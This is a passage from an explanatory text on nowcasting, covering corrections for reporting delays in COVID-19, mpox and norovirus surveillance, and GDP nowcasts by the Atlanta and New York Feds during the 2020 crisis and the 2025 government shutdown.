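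| Model | Typical error | Average overshoot | Width of 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth curves for deaths and delays, overdispersed delays | 13 | 2 | 48 |
| Same curves, simpler treatment of delays | 12 | 3 | 58 |
| Partial counts modelled directly, with a weekly cycle | 17 | 10 | 79 |
| NobBS, no moving window | 19 | 13 | 83 |
| NobBS, 14-day window | 18 | 10 | 70 |

NobBS (Nowcasting by Bayesian Smoothing) is a widely used package that estimates reporting delays and the course of the epidemic together. Giving it a 14-day window barely helped. Stoner and colleagues think the last three models overshot mainly because of how they handle the trend in deaths, which made them slow to follow a decline.

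The regional figures suggest that faster reporting also contributed to the overshoot. NobBS without a window overshot by 16 deaths a day in the South East, where reporting sped up, and by only 5 in the North East and Yorkshire, where it did not. The first model's ranges were about equally wide in the two regions, so the regions probably had similar death counts. But deaths may have fallen more slowly in the North East and Yorkshire, which would also have reduced the overshoot there. All 20 days came after the peak, so the test is weak evidence of how the models would perform in a growing epidemic.

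### New York City, spring 2020

New York City's health department used NobBS during its first COVID-19 wave, when laboratories confirmed about 203,000 cases in three months. From 24 March 2020 it made a nowcast every Monday with a three-week window and the package's default Poisson distribution. Staff had no time to compare alternatives during the emergency, but Greene, McGough and colleagues (2021) compared them afterwards in *Nowcasting for Real-Time COVID-19 Tracking in New York City*, using the final counts for 22 March to 31 May.

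| Settings | Average error, cases per day | Outcomes within the 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Three-week window, Poisson | 544 | 16% |
| Two-week window, negative binomial | 306 | 81% |

The window length affected the error more than the distribution did, while the distribution had more effect on the share of outcomes within the 95% range. Weekdays averaged 2,914 cases. A Poisson distribution with that mean has a standard deviation of 54, but about 310 would have been more realistic given how much the weekday counts varied. Even with the better settings, almost a fifth of outcomes fell outside the 95% range, partly because the range does not include the uncertainty from choosing the window.

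The nowcasts were mostly too high until mid-May and too low at the end of the month, which Greene and colleagues attribute to changes in the delays. Weekends caused further errors because fewer people got tested and the software could not adjust for the day of the week. When the researchers scored only weekdays, the Monday nowcasts with the better settings had an average error of 183 cases, or about 6%.

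Other errors came from the data. For one week, a laboratory reported its own address as the home address of every patient it tested. This distorted the neighbourhood estimates, and no choice of window or distribution would have corrected them.

From August 2020 the department used the negative binomial distribution and stopped showing estimates for weekends. It also used a two-week window, extended to three weeks when more than a tenth of the latest reports had taken over 14 days to arrive.

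The two-week window was not a general rule. The department used it again for mpox, a viral disease that spread through the city in 2022. Rohrer, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Nowcasting to Monitor Real-Time Mpox Trends During the 2022 Outbreak*, scored each window by the average probability that the nowcast gave to the correct range of counts. For cases by date of diagnosis, the score was 0.27 with a 14-day window and 0.47 with a 49-day window. But they could test the 49-day window only from late August, when the outbreak was already subsiding and easier to estimate, so the comparison is biased towards long windows. For cases by date of first symptoms, the 14-day window scored best.

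The daily nowcast reports also started late, on 19 September, although the department's leaders had asked in early August whether the outbreak had peaked. The later evaluation showed that the method would have estimated too few diagnoses just after the peak and too many later in August.

### Detecting growth in Italy

Officials often care more about whether an epidemic is growing than about the number of cases. They can judge this from the reproduction number, which is above 1 when the epidemic is growing. Missing reports make the latest estimates of it too low.

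Bizzotto, Guzzetta and colleagues (2024), in *Increasing situational awareness through nowcasting of the reproduction number*, tested a simple correction on Italian COVID-19 data. They divided each partial count by the share of the final count expected to have been reported by then, as in the hand-worked triangle, and updated the shares daily. They did this for 551 consecutive days from 29 June 2020 and compared the results with the reproduction number calculated from data published in April 2023.

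| Completeness of the latest day used | Typical age of that day | Median error, uncorrected | Median error, nowcast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 13 days | 0.042 | 0.017 |
| 70% | 8 days | 0.116 | 0.032 |

At 90% completeness, the correction more than halved the error. The nowcast at 70% was more accurate than the uncorrected figure at 90%, so officials could have had a better estimate for a date five days more recent. Both estimates are backcasts because they describe people who fell ill at least a week earlier.

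During the study, the reproduction number stayed above 1 for more than 15 days on five occasions. The table shows how many days after the start of each growth period each of the three methods detected growth. A negative number means the method signalled growth before it began.

| Start of growth | Uncorrected, 90% complete | Nowcast, 70% complete | Nowcast, 50% complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 September 2020 | 23 | 17 | 27 |
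| 22 December 2020 | 16 | 8 | −6 |
| 3 February 2021 | 30 | 7 | −4 |
| 1 July 2021 | 14 | 8 | 6 |
| 15 October 2021 | 13 | 7 | 5 |

The nowcast using data that were 70% complete detected growth 6 to 8 days sooner than the uncorrected figure in four of the five waves, and 23 days sooner in the February 2021 wave. Most of the typical gain came from using more recent data. When both methods used data that were 90% complete, the correction sped up detection by only one to three days in four of the five waves.

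Using even less complete data was risky. At 50% completeness, the nowcast was later than the uncorrected figure in September 2020, and it signalled a period of growth in July and August that did not meet the researchers' definition. Italy's official estimates referred to a date 14 days before publication, a lag the study supports as safe for uncorrected data. Health authorities also used the nowcast in their weekly assessments.

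### Mpox in England, 2022

The share of events that are ever recorded can change even when reporting delays stay the same. This happened with the dates of first symptoms in England's mpox outbreak. Local health teams collected the dates through long questionnaires, which became optional as cases mounted. The share of cases with a recorded date fell from over 90% before June 2022 to about 50% from mid-July.

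That drop alone would reduce the number of cases with a known date by 44%, even if just as many people were falling ill. A delay correction cannot restore the missing cases, because it estimates only the dates that will eventually be recorded. In *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England*, Overton, Abbott and colleagues (2023) report that their nowcasts by symptom date were too high from mid-June, because the model projected continued growth while fewer dates were being recorded. In early July the share of cases with a date stabilized, but the model extended the decline and its nowcasts became too low.

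Nowcasts by swab date were more reliable, since over 90% of cases had that date for most of the outbreak, but changes in laboratory processing complicated them. From 30 June, laboratories took an extra day to process each test, and from 6 July they stopped processing tests on Sundays. The researchers knew about both changes because they worked with the people who handled the data. They edited the older records as if the new routine had always applied, adding a day to the delays of earlier tests.

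Editing the data reduced the average interval score from 3.44 to 3.27 (lower is better) and raised the share of outcomes within the 95% range from 91% to 94%. The average gain is modest because most of it came in early July, just after the changes. Editing lets a model adapt at once, before a window fills with new reports, but it works only if someone tells the analyst what has changed.

The researchers also edited the symptom dates, adding two days to each delay because staff usually entered the symptom date after the case itself. This shrank the average bias by almost two thirds but worsened the interval score from 1.28 to 1.82, so it was not the consistent improvement they describe.

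Missing symptom dates can be filled in before correcting for delays. In *Near real-time surveillance of the SARS-CoV-2 epidemic with incomplete data* (2022), De Salazar, Lu and colleagues did this for Madrid, where 53% of the 32,723 cases reported by 27 March 2020 had no symptom date. For each of these cases, they drew a delay at random from cases with known dates that entered the records at about the same time. They matched cases by time because, while an epidemic is growing, most cases reported on a given day fell ill recently. Using the average delay over the whole epidemic would date their symptoms too early.

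After both steps, the estimated number of people falling ill peaked around 16 March, nine or ten days before reported cases did. This approach suits the English mpox problem, where officials knew about the cases but not when symptoms began. It assumes that cases without a symptom date have the same delays as those with one, and the curve became skewed when the researchers deliberately broke that assumption. A sharp change in the share of infections that are diagnosed would still bias the result.

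### Simple and complex methods in recent comparisons

*An application of nowcasting methods* (Mellor, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on laboratory-confirmed norovirus cases in England in the winter of 2023–24. About 20% of each week's cases were reported after the week had ended, so the official reports left out the latest week. The researchers estimated the missing week's cases every Sunday. Scores and errors are in cases per day.

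| Method | Uses partial reports | Weighted interval score | Average error | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat last week's counts | No | 7.73 | 7.73 | 0.1 seconds |
| Forecast from complete weeks | No | 4.57 | 7.18 | 50 seconds |
| epinowcast, a detailed Bayesian model | Yes | 3.03 | 4.07 | 10 minutes |
| Generalized additive model (smooth curves) | Yes | 2.29 | 3.39 | 10 seconds |

The forecast scored much better than the baseline mainly because it came with a range. Its central estimates were only slightly more accurate. Using the partial reports halved the error, so discarding the latest week wastes useful information. Of the two models that used these reports, the faster was also more accurate, although Mellor and colleagues note that short, fairly steady delays make norovirus an easy case.

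Johnson and colleagues later ran their version of the chain ladder on the same data. Its score was about 3.4, better than the forecast and a little worse than epinowcast. They also tested different settings on German COVID-19 hospitalizations, and the results show how much the best choice depends on the data:

- **More history.** Doubling the amount of past data improved the German score by 6%, and halving it made the score 8% worse.
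- **Separate delays for each weekday.** This improved the German score by 7%. For norovirus it made the score 26–51% worse, probably because it required older data and the delays had shifted since.
- **National delays for every age group.** This made the German score 14% worse overall and more than doubled it for children under five, whose reports arrived faster than the average.

While checking their code, they found a bug in the simple method included in the earlier German comparison by Wolffram and colleagues. Their corrected version scored 12% better on the national figures, so simple methods were more competitive in that comparison than the published results showed.

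They released the method as a free R package, and the package's page, *Baseline nowcast*, also recommends it as a baseline for testing new methods. The US CDC, the Dutch public health institute and the Massachusetts health department publish nowcasts, and the British and German agencies use them internally. Most surveillance systems still show uncorrected figures or leave out the most recent dates.

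An agency should keep a second method running in case early reports are unusually sparse, as they were for norovirus in the week ending 14 January 2024. Both models that relied on those reports greatly underestimated cases, while the forecast, which used only complete weeks, was unaffected. An average of the three models had a smaller error than either model that relied on early reports. A sudden gap between a nowcast and a forecast can mean that the trend in cases has changed or that reports are late, and the staff who process the reports may be able to tell which.

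## Building a nowcast from faster indicators

Economists have no early reports of GDP to scale up, so until the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes its first figure for a quarter, they infer GDP from faster series such as employment, retail sales and industrial production. The Federal Reserve Banks of Atlanta and New York publish such nowcasts. For the second quarter of 2020, both were wrong by 20 percentage points or more at some stage.

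### Bridge equations

According to the Atlanta Fed's *GDPNow* page, the bank's model imitates the way BEA builds the official figure. It works in four steps:

1. Forecast every monthly figure for the quarter that is not out yet.
2. Average the three months of each series and calculate the growth since the previous quarter.
3. Convert that growth into the growth of one of 13 components of GDP, such as exports, with a *bridge equation*. This is a regression on past quarters: component growth = *a* + *b* × growth of the monthly series.
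4. Add up the 13 components.

In a crisis, the result depends heavily on the first step. Suppose that a monthly index of output stands at 100 in January and February, 94 in March, 84 in April, 88 in May and 92 in June. The first quarter's average is 98 and the second's is 88, a fall of 10.2%. BEA quotes growth at an annual rate, meaning the change if the quarter's pace continued for a year, so the fall becomes 0.898⁴ − 1, or −35%. A forecaster who assumes that output will stay at its latest level gets these estimates along the way:

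| Latest month released | April, May and June in the estimate | Annualized growth |
|---|---|---|
| March | 94, 94, 94 | −15% |
| April | 84, 84, 84 | −46% |
| May | 84, 88, 88 | −39% |
| June | 84, 88, 92 | −35% |

The estimate is too high before the April figure arrives and too low afterward, although every published figure is correct. GDPNow forecasts the missing months with more complex methods, but in 2020 its estimates followed a similar path.

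The Atlanta Fed does not adjust GDPNow by judgment, and it leaves the code unchanged until BEA publishes its first estimate. This makes GDPNow's record a fair test of the model, but it also meant that nobody could adjust the estimates for the lockdowns in April 2020. Much of the target quarter often still lies ahead when GDPNow estimates its growth. On 25 November 2026, for example, it estimated growth of 2.9% for a quarter with five weeks left.

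### Mixed-frequency regression

A *mixed-frequency regression* skips the forecasts of missing months and links quarterly GDP directly to the months that are already out:

GDP growth = *c* + *d*₀ × latest month + *d*₁ × month before + *d*₂ × two months before + … + error

Foroni, Marcellino and Stevanovic (2020), in *Forecasting the Covid-19 Recession and Recovery*, use 12 monthly lags of a single indicator in most of their models. Estimating a separate coefficient for each lag takes a lot of data when GDP provides only four observations a year. A restricted version, MIDAS (mixed-data sampling), replaces the separate coefficients with one slope and a curve that sets the weight of each month:

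weight of the month *j* months back = exp(*θ*₁*j* + *θ*₂*j*²) ÷ the sum of this expression over all months

If *θ*₁ is −0.69 and *θ*₂ is 0, the latest month gets a weight of 50%, the one before 25% and the one before that 12.5%. The model has two shape parameters and a slope to estimate instead of a dozen coefficients.

When another month of data comes out, the economist switches to a regression that includes it. Forecasts of later quarters also have their own regressions, so the economist doesn't have to predict the indicator. Foroni and colleagues put one indicator in each regression and average the results of different models.

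### Factor models and the surprise in each release

The New York Fed uses a *dynamic factor model*, which assumes that a few hidden factors drive many published series. Almuzara, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0*, describe a version with 35 series. Leaving out a slow trend in GDP growth, the model for each series is

value in month *t* = average + loadings × factors in month *t* + the series' own error

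The loadings measure how strongly the series responds to each factor. The factors depend on their own past values, so the model can predict next month's factors and, from them, every figure that is not out yet. It treats quarterly GDP growth as a weighted sum of monthly growth. For the second quarter,

quarterly growth ≈ (February + 2 × March + 3 × April + 2 × May + June) ÷ 3

In the example above, this gives about −10%, close to the exact −10.2%. A third of the total weight falls on February and March, before the quarter begins. April counts three times as much as June, so a recovery in June does little to offset a collapse in April.

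When a figure comes out, the nowcast moves only if the figure differs from the model's prediction. Economists call the difference *news*. Suppose that there is one factor, with an expected value of 0 and a variance of 1, and that retail sales growth equals the factor plus noise with a variance of 1. The model predicts sales growth of 0, and the release shows −2. The weight of the news is

factor variance ÷ (factor variance + noise variance) = 1 ÷ 2

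so the estimate of the factor falls by 1. If GDP growth moves by two points for each unit of the factor, the nowcast falls by two points. Had the model already predicted −2, the same release would have left the nowcast unchanged.

News can therefore be positive even when the data are very bad. In May 2020, housing figures that were less bad than predicted raised the New York nowcast slightly, to −30.5%, according to FXStreet's *NY Fed's GDP Nowcast for Q2 2020 rises slightly to -30.5%* (2020). In ordinary times, news changes the nowcast only slightly. The New York Fed's *Nowcasting Report* (2018) for 3 August 2018 shows that weak trade and survey data lowered that week's nowcast by 0.2 points.

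### The second quarter of 2020, release by release

The table shows both nowcasts of annualized growth as the banks published them. New York updated its figure on Fridays, and Atlanta after major releases.

| Date in 2020 | Main new data | New York Fed | Atlanta Fed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April | March employment | −0.4% | |
| 30 April | Atlanta's first estimate | | −12.1% |
| 1 May | Manufacturing survey, construction | −9.3% | −16.6% |
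| 8 May | April employment | −31.2% | −34.9% |
| 15 May | April retail sales and industrial production | | −42.8% |
| 28 May | April durable goods | | −40.4% |
| 29 May | April consumer spending | −35.5% | −51.2% |
| 4 June | April international trade | | −53.8% |
| 5 June | May employment | −25.5% | −49.1% |
| 26 June and 1 July | May consumer spending | −16.3% | −36.8% |
| 10 July | Job openings, producer prices | −15.3% | |
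| Last estimate | | −13.7% | −32.1% |

The first official figure, published on 30 July in the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product, 2nd Quarter 2020 (Advance Estimate) and Annual Update* (2020), was −32.9%. The third estimate, published two months later, was −31.4% (Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2020).

At the start of April, the models had almost no data on the lockdowns. The first hard data for March, mostly on jobs, had lowered the New York estimate by only 0.7 points (Sengezer 2020, *NY Fed's GDP Nowcast for Q2 2020 slumps to -0.4%*). The April employment report then lowered it by 22 points in a week, according to ForexLive's *NY Fed Nowcast plunges to -31.22% after jobs report*. ForexLive had ignored both nowcasts until then because they were using old data.

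The Atlanta Fed and New York Fed estimates diverged from late May. The Atlanta Fed's estimate fell almost 11 points on 29 May, when the April figures for consumer spending came out (Atlanta Fed, 2020). New York's estimate reached its low the same day, and Sengezer (2020), in *NY Fed's GDP Nowcast for Q2 2020 falls to -35.5%*, attributed the fall to inventories and consumption. A week later, New York's estimate had risen 10 points after good news on jobs, surveys and trade (Sengezer, 2020, *NY Fed's GDP Nowcast for Q2 2020 rebounds to -25.5%*).

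The New York Fed's estimate kept rising through June, when FXStreet (2020) reported further good news from manufacturing and consumption. It had almost stopped changing by 10 July, according to *NY Fed's GDP Nowcast for Q2 2020 stands at -15.3%* (Sengezer, 2020). *NY Fed's GDP Nowcast for Q3 2020 rises to 16.8%* (FXStreet, 2020) gives its last Q2 value as −13.7%. The Atlanta Fed's estimate also rose, but from a much lower point, going from −36.8% on 1 July to −35.2% at the next update, according to *Atlanta Fed forecasts 35.2% GDP contraction in the second quarter* (FXStreet, 2020). Xinhua (2020) reported its last estimate, −32.1%, the day before the official release.

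### Why the nowcasts missed

The errors in the Atlanta Fed's model resemble those in the bridge-equation example. At the end of April, the unreleased months included the collapse, and in early June they included the recovery. The Atlanta Fed warned at the time that, beyond its usual dynamics, the model did not account for the effect of COVID-19 on upcoming reports. Once the May and June data replaced the forecasts, the final estimate was within a percentage point of the official figure.

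New York's final error, 19 points, is harder to explain because nearly all the monthly data were in by then. The bank's nowcast also missed in the next quarter. In mid-October it was 13.8% for the third quarter, according to Sengezer (2020), in *US*, and the official figure two weeks later was 33.1%. In both quarters the late nowcast had the right sign and about 42% of the right size. It seems more likely that the model translated extreme monthly data into GDP changes that were too small than that it was too optimistic, since an optimistic model would have missed in the same direction both times. The bank estimated that version of the model on only the latest 15 years of data, according to Almuzara and colleagues, and before 2020 those years contained no movements on this scale.

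If the conversion was too weak, New York's good estimates in May were partly luck. The model probably expected the slump to continue into May and June, which offset the weak conversion. When those months turned out better than predicted, the offset disappeared, and more data made the nowcast worse. Two quarters are too few to prove this, but it would also explain why the nowcast was more accurate 12 weeks before the release than one day before it.

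Spring 2020 also brought, in many series at once, the sudden shifts in average level that Castle, Fawcett and Hendry had warned about. After a shift, a model with fixed averages keeps predicting a return to the old level in the months for which it has no data.

Foroni and colleagues give other reasons why models fail in a crisis. Models describe average behaviour, while crises are rare extremes. The shocks are larger, and the relations between series change. Each crisis also has a different source, so the indicators that were useful in the last one may not be useful now. Each problem has a sophisticated remedy, such as coefficients that vary over time, but estimating these remedies reliably would take data from many past crises.

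### What weekly data added

In late March 2020, with the monthly figures for April more than a month away, economists introduced the Weekly Economic Index. *Tracking the COVID‑19 Economy with the Weekly Economic Index (WEI)* (2020), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, explains how the index combines daily and weekly series, including retail sales, fuel sales, unemployment claims, tax withholding, electricity output and railroad traffic. The index is the first *principal component* of these series, the weighted average that captures as much of their shared movement as possible. Its scale matches GDP growth over four quarters, so a reading of −5% means that GDP would be 5% lower than a year earlier if that week's conditions lasted a whole quarter.

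Averaging the index over a quarter gives an estimate of four-quarter growth. To get the annualized growth of the latest quarter, the economist has to remove the three quarters before it:

implied growth = (1 + index average)⁴ ÷ [(1 + *g*₁)(1 + *g*₂)(1 + *g*₃)] − 1

Here *g*₁, *g*₂ and *g*₃ are the annualized growth rates of the previous three quarters. If they were 2%, 2% and −5%, an index average of −9.7% would imply growth of −32.7%. The actual index implied −33.1% for the second quarter of 2020, 0.2 points from the first official figure. For the first quarter, it implied −5.4%, compared with an official −5.0%.

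Such close agreement is partly luck, because the formula magnifies errors. An index average of −9.2% instead of −9.7% would imply growth of −31.2%, so a half-point change in the index changes the result by a point and a half. The economists also added three series to the index after March, and the later revision of GDP to −31.4% widened the gap to 1.7 points. Even so, the index was clearly more accurate than New York's last estimate.

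The index was more valuable for its timing than for its final match. It fell as low as −11.5% and began to recover in the week of 2 May. By the formula, a full quarter at that low would have meant annualized growth of about −38%. The weekly data had already shown the scale of the collapse by the first week of May, before the April employment report, when the Atlanta nowcast was about −17% and the New York nowcast was −9%.

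Weekly readings are revised several times, though. In 2020, the second revision added a series on temporary staffing that was stronger than the other labor data, so the revised reading usually overshot the final value. When published, it was often also higher than the first estimate for the following week, which looked like a downturn. Comparing only first estimates across weeks avoids this false signal.

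*Real-Time Real Economic Activity* (Diebold, 2020) followed a similar index that the Philadelphia Fed updates about eight times a month. The index combines weekly unemployment claims with four monthly series and GDP, and a value of 0 means average growth.

- **19 March.** New claims had risen from 0.2 to 0.3 million a week. The index did not move, because the model treated the rise as noise.
- **26 March to 7 May.** Claims ran into the millions and the index plunged. It then climbed almost back to 0 as each week's claims were bad but less bad than the last.
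- **8 May to 5 June.** The April employment report pushed the index down again, and it recovered fully only with the May report.

Data available in late June showed that growth had returned to average by early or mid-May, so the weekly claims had given roughly the right timing. The employment report covered April, but the model carried April's weakness forward to the end of May, so the index stayed low for weeks after the recovery began.

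### Estimating a model through a crisis

Once a crisis is over, its data remain in the sample and can distort every later estimate. Suppose that an indicator *x* and GDP growth *y* both have an average of zero, and that *y* equals *x* in ordinary quarters. In 100 such quarters, the sum of *x*² is 100 and the sum of *x* × *y* is also 100, so the estimated slope is 1. Now add one crisis quarter with *x* = −10 and *y* = −30. The slope becomes

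(100 + 300) ÷ (100 + 100) = 2

A single quarter of data has as much influence as the other 100 quarters combined, and in ordinary times the model now reacts twice as strongly as it should. A forecaster can reduce this effect in several ways.

**Dropping the extreme months** restores the slope of 1 and suits a forecaster who expects ordinary times. But it discards the only evidence on how GDP responds to a shock of that size, and it makes the model's ranges too narrow for the next such shock.

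**Letting volatility change** keeps the crisis quarter in the data but gives it less weight. If the model estimates that errors in that quarter were 10 times their usual size, the quarter gets 1/100 of the usual weight, and the slope is 103 ÷ 101, or 1.02. Volatility usually changes gradually in these models, so the ranges stay wide for some time after a shock.

**Adding outlier terms** handles a one-off extreme without assuming that the following months will be volatile too. In the redesigned New York model, an outlier term multiplies the usual size of a shock by a number between 2 and 5, and it can apply to a single series or to a factor. In the retail sales example, a surprise of −20 would normally lower the factor by 10. An outlier term of 5 on the noise raises the noise variance to 25 and cuts the weight on the surprise to 1/26, so the factor falls by only 0.8. With the same term on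 the factor, the weight is 25/26 and the factor falls by 19.2. One release isn't enough to tell which is right, but comparing series can help, because a real collapse shows up in many of them at once.

**Correcting by past errors**, or *intercept correction*, leaves the model alone and adjusts its output. In the standard form, the forecaster adds the latest error to the next forecast. If the average of the outcome has shifted by *d* and the usual errors are independent with a variance of *σ*², the expected squared error is

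- without the correction: *d*² + *σ*²
- with the correction: 2*σ*²

The correction helps only if the shift is larger than the model's typical error. When nothing has shifted, it doubles the squared error.

### Borrowing the errors of the financial crisis

In the first quarter of a crisis, the forecaster has no recent crisis error to add to the forecast. Foroni and colleagues therefore used the errors that the same models would have made from the third quarter of 2008. They tested this on US growth in the first quarter of 2020, using the monthly data available at the end of April. A second approach, *similarity estimation*, fitted the models only to the years 2008 to 2011. The official growth figure was −4.8%.

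| Indicator in the models | Average nowcast, no change | With errors from the financial crisis | Fitted to 2008–11 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | −1.3% | −0.5% | −4.2% |
| Employment | 2.0% | 0.9% | −0.6% |
| Corporate bond spread | −0.4% | −2.9% | 1.2% |
| Share price volatility | −0.3% | −4.7% | −7.6% |
| Survey of purchasing managers | 2.1% | −1.5% | −0.7% |
| Financial conditions index | 3.0% | −0.9% | −0.6% |

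Every unadjusted nowcast was too optimistic, missing the official figure by an average of 5.6 points. Adding the old errors reduced the average miss to 3.2 points, and similarity estimation reduced it to 3.6. Each method improved five of the six nowcasts and made one worse. Similarity estimation used only 15 quarters, hardly more than the number of coefficients in some of the models, so its near-perfect result for industrial production may be due to chance.

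The choice of indicator mattered as much as the correction. US industrial production fell by more than 5% in March 2020, while employment fell by only 0.5%, so models using employment showed little sign of the shutdown. Industrial production had also been the best of the six indicators in the financial crisis and the years after it. From 2008 to 2013, the best model using it had an error 38% lower than a model that used only past GDP. Those tests used revised data, which probably made the models look more accurate than they would have been with the data available at the time.

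The corrected forecasts for later quarters did much worse than the nowcasts. Foroni and colleagues also applied the correction to the median forecast in a survey of professional forecasters:

| Quarter of 2020 | Survey median | With errors from the financial crisis | First official figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.7% | −1.7% | −4.8% |
| Second | 2.1% | −7.4% | −32.9% |
| Third | 2.0% | −4.1% | 33.1% |
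| Fourth | 2.1% | −0.6% | 4.0% |

The correction moved the forecasts for the first two quarters in the right direction, though not nearly far enough in the second, and moved those for the last two in the wrong direction. It built in a slow recovery because the recovery after 2008 had been slow. With industrial production or employment as the indicator, the corrected forecasts suggested that GDP might not regain its pre-pandemic level even by the end of 2022, but the official growth rates imply that it did so in the second quarter of 2021. Errors from past crises can help forecasters estimate the size of an initial fall, but using them also carries over the shape of the earlier recovery.

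### The redesigned New York model

The New York Fed suspended its nowcast in September 2021 because the volatile pandemic data had made the model hard to estimate. Liberty Street Economics announced its relaunch two years later. The new model allows for changing volatility and outliers, and it includes a slow-moving trend in growth and a COVID factor that is active only from March to September 2020. Almuzara and colleagues then reconstructed what the model would have estimated in earlier quarters, using the data vintages available at the time.

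| Date in 2020 | Published at the time | Reconstructed with the new model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April | −0.4% | −2.2% |
| 8 May | −31.2% | −143.1% |
| 15 May | −31.1% | −105.4% |
| Last estimate | −13.7% | −36.6% |

The last reconstructed figure is only 3.7 points from the first official one, but it was not a real-time estimate, because nobody in April 2020 could have built a factor set to turn off in September. Diebold distinguishes vintage data from vintage information, which also includes the models, methods and judgment available at the time. Only nowcasts recorded at the time meet that stricter standard, and the one for this quarter was −13.7%.

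The path to −36.6% is also alarming because it included an annual rate below −100%. That is impossible, since an economy cannot lose more than all of its output. Almuzara and colleagues regard the large swings as a sign of flexibility and note that the model's ranges stayed fairly tight. But the ranges were too tight, because the 68% range was about 6.5 points wide after the April update, yet the estimate moved by more than 100 points within weeks. By the end of the quarter the range was 2.8 points wide and did not include the official figure.

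The financial crisis is a better test of the redesign because the COVID factor does not affect it. For the last quarter of 2008, the reconstructed nowcast was still 2.7% on 10 October, almost a month after Lehman Brothers failed. It ended at −2.6%, compared with a first official figure of −3.8% and a third estimate of −6.3%.

In calmer times the new model is slightly more accurate than the old one. Its average squared error just before the release was 1.3 from 2006 to 2019, compared with 1.5 for the old model. From the end of 2020 to early 2023 its error was 7.7, only about 14% lower than the 9.0 that would have come from guessing 2% growth every quarter. The model estimated growth of 4.1% and 1.9% for the first two quarters of 2022, when the first official figures showed GDP shrinking.

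### When the official data stopped

The US government shutdown that began on 1 October 2025 interrupted both the data used to build nowcasts and the data on the outcome they estimate. Wiseman (2025) expected delays to the monthly jobs report, due that Friday, and to the weekly figures on unemployment claims. The consumer price index came out nine days late, and agencies postponed the jobs and retail sales reports indefinitely, according to Bloomberg's *How the Shutdown Has Cut Off Key Data Guiding the Fed* (2025).

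*Gross Domestic Product, 3rd Quarter 2025 (Initial Estimate) and Corporate Profits (Preliminary)* (Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2025) gave the first GDP figure for the third quarter and combined the usual first and second estimates. It was due on 30 October, 30 days after the quarter ended, but came out on 23 December, after 84 days. The disruption continued after the shutdown, as the Bureau of Economic Analysis (2025) also postponed the first estimate for the fourth quarter because it lacked source data.

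The longer wait for GDP would have made a nowcast more valuable if its predictors had still arrived on time. But only seven of the 35 series in the New York model come from private firms or regional Federal Reserve banks, and nearly all the rest depend on federal agencies. The Daily Economy's *Business Conditions Monthly August 2025* (2025) announced that its indicators, which rely on official data, would be unavailable until normal publication resumed.

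The two Federal Reserve nowcasts continued during the government shutdown. Fox Business' *Government shutdown blocks key GDP data release* reported Atlanta's estimate of third-quarter GDP growth as 3.9% on 27 October, and New York's as 2.35% on 31 October, with a 50% range of 1.32% to 3.41%. The first official figure was 4.3%, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product, 3rd Quarter 2025 (Updated Estimate), GDP by Industry* (2026) raised it to 4.4% in January. Atlanta's estimate was close, and New York's was about two points too low. Both official figures were above New York's range, but an outcome should fall outside a 50% range half the time.

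Both estimates were backcasts of a quarter that had ended a month earlier, but they lacked official September data that would normally have been published by then. A forecaster can prepare for the next interruption by keeping a version of the model that uses only private and regional surveys, and comparing its errors with the full model's in normal times. The difference shows how much accuracy the forecaster would lose in a shutdown.
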